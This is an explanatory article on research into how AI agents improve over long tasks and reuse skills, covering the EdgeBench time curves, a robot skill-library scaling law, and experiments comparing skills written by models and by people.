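*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's research group Seed published in July 2026, measures how agents improve during one very long task. It has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. In one task, the agent has to use the detectors' raw data to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. Agents get at least 12 hours per task, while human experts spent an average of 57 hours and up to 320.

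Each agent works in a sealed workspace, where it can run its own tests. When it submits something, a separate system that it cannot inspect runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. That system also scores the workspace at fixed intervals without telling the agent. The researchers record the best score so far, from 0 to 100. They gave five models three 12-hour runs on every task and ran some for longer, totaling about 38,000 hours.

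| Average best score after | 2 h | 4 h | 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 31.0 |

Every model reached about 70% or more of its final score in the first two hours. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points in the next two hours and 0.4 in the last two.

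The researchers fitted these averages with an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S is the score after time t, S_max is the ceiling it approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how sharply it rises around that point. The curve fits all five models closely. It also fits 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, though with fewer models. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first six and a half hours, its forecasts for the rest of the 12 hours were typically off by less than one point.

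A close fit is partly to be expected, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Scores on individual tasks do not follow the curve. On the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, and 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Much of its progress came in a single hour, when it stopped rewriting the whole analysis and worked on the part that was losing it the most points.

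### How progress speeds further progress

The curve follows from a simple growth law. Let y be the share of its ceiling that a model has reached, so that y = S/S_max. Then

dy/d(ln t) = β · y · (1 − y)

*EdgeBench* explains the law by treating a task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score. An achievement the agent already has can help it reach one it lacks. For example, a working data pipeline makes it possible to test a better model. The agent's rate of progress therefore depends on the number of links between achievements it has and those it lacks. Progress speeds up as the agent gains achievements, then slows as fewer remain. If 100 achievements are all linked to one another, an agent that has 10 of them has 10 × 90 = 900 useful links. With 50 it has 2,500, and with 90 it has 900 again.

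This equation describes accumulation, but it gives the rate per unit of *logarithmic* time. The researchers justify this by assuming that each increase in difficulty multiplies the number of possibilities an agent has to search. If each level has twice as many possibilities as the one below, an agent that searches at a constant speed has to double its total time to clear one more level. The table applies the law to a model with β = 1 and a midpoint of one hour.

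| Period | Share of ceiling, start to end | Gain in percentage points | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 15 minutes | 11% to 20% | 9 | 71 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 20% to 33% | 13 | 53 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 33% to 50% | 17 | 33 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 50% to 67% | 17 | 17 |
| 2 to 4 hours | 67% to 80% | 13 | 7 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 80% to 89% | 9 | 2 |

Gains per doubling of time rise and then fall. Gains per hour fall throughout unless β is above 1, in which case they rise until y reaches (β − 1)/(2β). A curve through Opus 4.8's scores at 2, 4 and 12 hours has a β of about 1.05, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a ceiling of about 54, and it matches the model's scores at 6, 8 and 10 hours to within 0.3 points. On that curve, gains per hour start to fall once the model reaches about 2% of its ceiling, and running it for 24 hours instead of 12 would add about 1.5 points.

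The data also don't show that the growth law is the right explanation, because three other S-curves fit almost equally well. The researchers' curve had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 for the others. A straight line against the logarithm of time did much worse, at 0.717. The researchers acknowledge that the S-curves are close, and say they chose theirs because they found its mechanism more plausible.

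Two of the rival curves can arise without accumulation. The first assumes that tasks differ in how long they take, with times spread along a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average score then follows an S-shaped curve even if no achievement helps with another. The second assumes repeated, independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. An agent with a 10% chance on each attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 88% in twenty, although it learns nothing between them. Progress per doubling of time is fastest at half the ceiling under the growth law and at about 63% of the ceiling under the curve for repeated attempts. But Opus 4.8 seems to pass both points within the first hour and a half, so most of a 12-hour run provides little evidence about which curve is right.

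### One long run or six short ones

*EdgeBench* reports an experiment that separates learning from luck, which the shape of the curve cannot do. Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks under two conditions, with 12 hours per task in each. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files, its results and the feedback it had received. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, kept nothing between them, and received the best of the six scores. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1.

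This is these studies' strongest evidence of accumulation outside the weights, because both versions had the same model, tasks and total time. If scores rose only because of having more chances, the restarts would have scored just as high.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what the agent accumulated. A continuous run keeps half-finished work as well as lessons, and a five-hour job cannot fit into two hours, however much an agent has learned. Another experiment suggests that memory matters too. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. The gap was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Both versions could save files, so the benefit came from having more of the history in context. Neither experiment equalises computing power, and a model with a longer context generally uses more of it.

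Newer models also gain more from the same amount of experience. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 scored similarly on their first attempt, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain doubled about every three months, growing roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The researchers call this learning speed, though a better programmer would also gain more in two hours without learning any faster. The doubling can't continue indefinitely on this measure because scores can't exceed 100.

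All of this applies within a single task. When an agent moves to the next task in the benchmark, it starts again with only its weights. The case for accumulation depends on savings that carry over between tasks.

### A robot that keeps its lessons

Nie and colleagues designed their robot system, Teach-and-Grow Learning, to produce such savings. They point out that developers normally teach a robot an unfamiliar task by collecting new data and training it further, and then have to check that it can still do everything else. Their system does not change the model's weights. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra analyzes a few demonstrations, identifies what each stage achieves, and records this as a "Skill Block".

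A block for picking up a can of soup, for example, records the goal, the objects it applies to, the general approach, how to tell whether the grip has held, and what to do if it hasn't. It leaves out the positions and movements from the demonstration, which the robot works out afresh each time. Blocks that pass a test go into a library. A separate memory stores what went wrong in earlier attempts and how the robot recovered.

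The researchers propose a scaling law for this kind of learning. They give every past experience a score between 0 and 1 for how usable it still is. The score depends on how reliable the evidence is, how much it adds to what the robot already covers, whether the robot can find it, whether it still applies to current scenes, and whether it works with the existing blocks. The total of these scores, X, is the robot's effective reusable experience. Two robots that have stored the same number of episodes can therefore have very different values of X. To keep the law from being circular, the researchers require the scoring rule to be set in advance, without reference to how the robot does on later tasks. The law then predicts

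future error = E∞ + A · X^(−α)

E∞ is a floor, A is a coefficient and α is an exponent. A second equation of the same form predicts how much teaching each new task will take.

This is the same form as a scaling law for pretraining, with experience in place of parameters or data. If α were 0.3, halving the error above the floor would take about ten times the reusable experience. It would probably take an even larger multiple of *recorded* experience, since later episodes tend to repeat what the robot already knows and add less to X. If X grew only as the square root of the number of episodes, the same halving would take about 100 times as many episodes. A robot that learned exactly as its designers hope would still face diminishing returns, but in experience, which it collects as it works, instead of in training compute, which a developer has to buy. That could be a very good exchange.

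Nobody has yet fitted this law to data. On two standard simulated tests, the system succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO and 92.4% on a harder version, but those results don't measure how it improves as its library grows. The only direct test of growth is a small pilot on two related tasks. The robot succeeded in none of six trials with six blocks in its library, and in four of six after it learned two more blocks from demonstrations. If the extra blocks made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all four successes came with the larger library. On another task, the original six blocks already solved all three test cases, so the new ones could not improve the result.

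The exponents have not been measured, because two library sizes are too few to determine a curve with three unknown constants. The researchers say that estimating them would require holding the models and tools fixed, measuring X before each new batch of tasks, fitting the law to the early batches, and checking whether it predicts the later ones.

Sharing lessons between robots is also only a proposal. It could save a fleet most of the work of discovering a skill, but each robot would still have to adapt the skill to its own body and surroundings and test it again.

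Nie and colleagues also argue that the total work a library requires should grow no faster than the number of skills in it, because each new skill needs only local checks. They add that this fails if every skill has to be compatible with every other. In that case, a library of 100 skills has 4,950 pairs to check.

### Choosing from a crowded library

A larger library also gives an agent more chances to pick the wrong entry. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (January 2026), Li gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a request and a list of 5 to 200 invented skills, and asked which skill fitted. Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% of the time with 200.

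The results fit a curve that is nearly the mirror image of the one in *EdgeBench*:

accuracy = a / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

Here n is the number of skills, a is the accuracy with a small library, and κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of a. κ was about 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o, and γ was above 1.5 for both. Because γ is greater than 1, a library can become less useful as it grows. If requests are spread evenly over the skills and a wrong choice means failure, a library of 20 skills is equivalent to about 19 that are always chosen correctly. On the fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini, the equivalent number peaks at about 45 when the library holds 110 skills and falls to 40 when it holds 200.

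Much of the difficulty in choosing the right skill comes from similarity between skills. When 20 skills were clearly distinct, both models chose correctly every time. Li then paired each skill with another that had a similar description but a different function, such as averaging a list of numbers instead of adding them up. With the total held at 20, accuracy fell by 18 to 30%. This is a problem for accumulation because an agent that practises related tasks will tend to save similar skills. Sorting skills into categories, so that the model picks a category first and then a skill within it, restored some of the accuracy.

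GPT-4o is now an old model, and the skills were artificial. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested newer models with 34,198 real skills from public code repositories. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench. Each task comes with skills that people wrote for that kind of work, and the researchers made those skills progressively harder to find. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

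| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed | Points above no skills |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| The same, but the agent decides whether to load them | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| The same, mixed with distracting skills | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| The agent searches the whole collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| The agent searches the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4% | 3.0 |
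| None | 35.4% | – |

Most of the benefit disappeared before the agent had to search a large library. In the third row it typically had only five skills to consider, and it had less trouble telling them apart than recognising that a skill was worth opening. Claude loaded all the relevant skills in 49% of runs when they were the only ones present, and in 31% when there were distractions. The two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse with skills from the general collection than with none, perhaps because they spent effort following unhelpful instructions.

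An agent can recover some of the loss by studying the skills it finds and rewriting them for the task before starting. On a separate test of command-line work, searching and rewriting together raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. But the agent has to repeat this rewriting for every task, so reuse saves less work than the library's size would suggest.

### Skills written by people and by models

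An agent that accumulates skills by itself also has to write good ones. The main SkillsBench experiment compares agents with and without skills written by people, on 87 tasks in eight fields. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting work. All three then scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written. In other cases, writing them took effort away from the task, or the skills contained errors stated as fact. *SoK* (2026) reports a much smaller loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. Human-written skills also lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks in that version. The largest drop, 39 points,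 came where the model already did well without skills and the skills gave it conflicting guidance.

These results are weaker evidence against accumulation than they seem. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them straight away. The agents had not attempted the task, so they had no experience to record and could only write down what they already believed, which unsurprisingly added little.

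The comparison may also make human-written skills look more useful than they usually are. Liu and colleagues describe a task that involves finding the days when rivers flooded. Its three human-written skills explain how to download the water levels, give the exact address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting the days. Together they come close to a full solution. The SkillsBench team asked for skills that apply to a whole class of problems and rejected submissions that gave away answers. Even so, an agent that finds a general skill in a library will rarely get as much help as these three skills provide.

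A later experiment, *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds the missing practice by letting a model try out and revise its skills before the final test. The model attempts a task with a draft skill, reads the record of what went wrong and writes one or two new versions. A separate reviewer, which has not seen the model's reasoning, rejects versions that make no real change or that the model never opens. The model can try up to four versions. The table shows the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna.

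| Source of the skills | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| The model, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| The model, with Anthropic's tool for writing skills | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier method with two rounds of revision | 54.5% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞, with its original instructions for revising skills | 55.9% |
| Skill∞, after improving those instructions | 60.7% |

Practice and testing account for most of the difference between a model that writes useless skills and one that writes better skills than people do. Using the refined skills, the agent passed 30.5% of attempts at 19 tasks that it had never solved with human-written skills or with none. The refined skills also beat human-written ones when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the agent software. Human-written skills were still better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance, by 10 to 17 points.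 The value of a skill in those fields may lie in specialist knowledge that a model cannot discover by trial and error.

The method works only where a computer can check the result. Extra practice also brings diminishing returns here. On a set of tasks where the method worked well, the success rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% after the model had tried one new version of the skill, and 82.5% after eight. The first version added 35 points, and the next seven together added another 35.

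The last row of the table comes closest to learning that carries over from one task to another. Before writing any of the 83 skills, the model applied its revision method to that method's own instructions. It tested changes on practice tasks from several fields and kept those that led to better skills. One change made the standard of evidence stricter, so that a revision counted as a fix only if the agent made progress on the step that had failed. The improved instructions helped with tasks in many fields and raised the overall success rate by 4.8 points.

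Improving the instructions used about as many tokens as writing eleven skills. Spread over 83 skills, that adds about 13% to the tokens used for each, and over a thousand it would add about 1%. But the instructions stay the same after that, and every skill starts from the same generic template, so the model can't draw on the first 82 skills to write the 83rd with fewer tokens. In the earlier illustration, this means b is zero across these skills, because the model learned once how to write better skills but each one still takes about as much work as the first.
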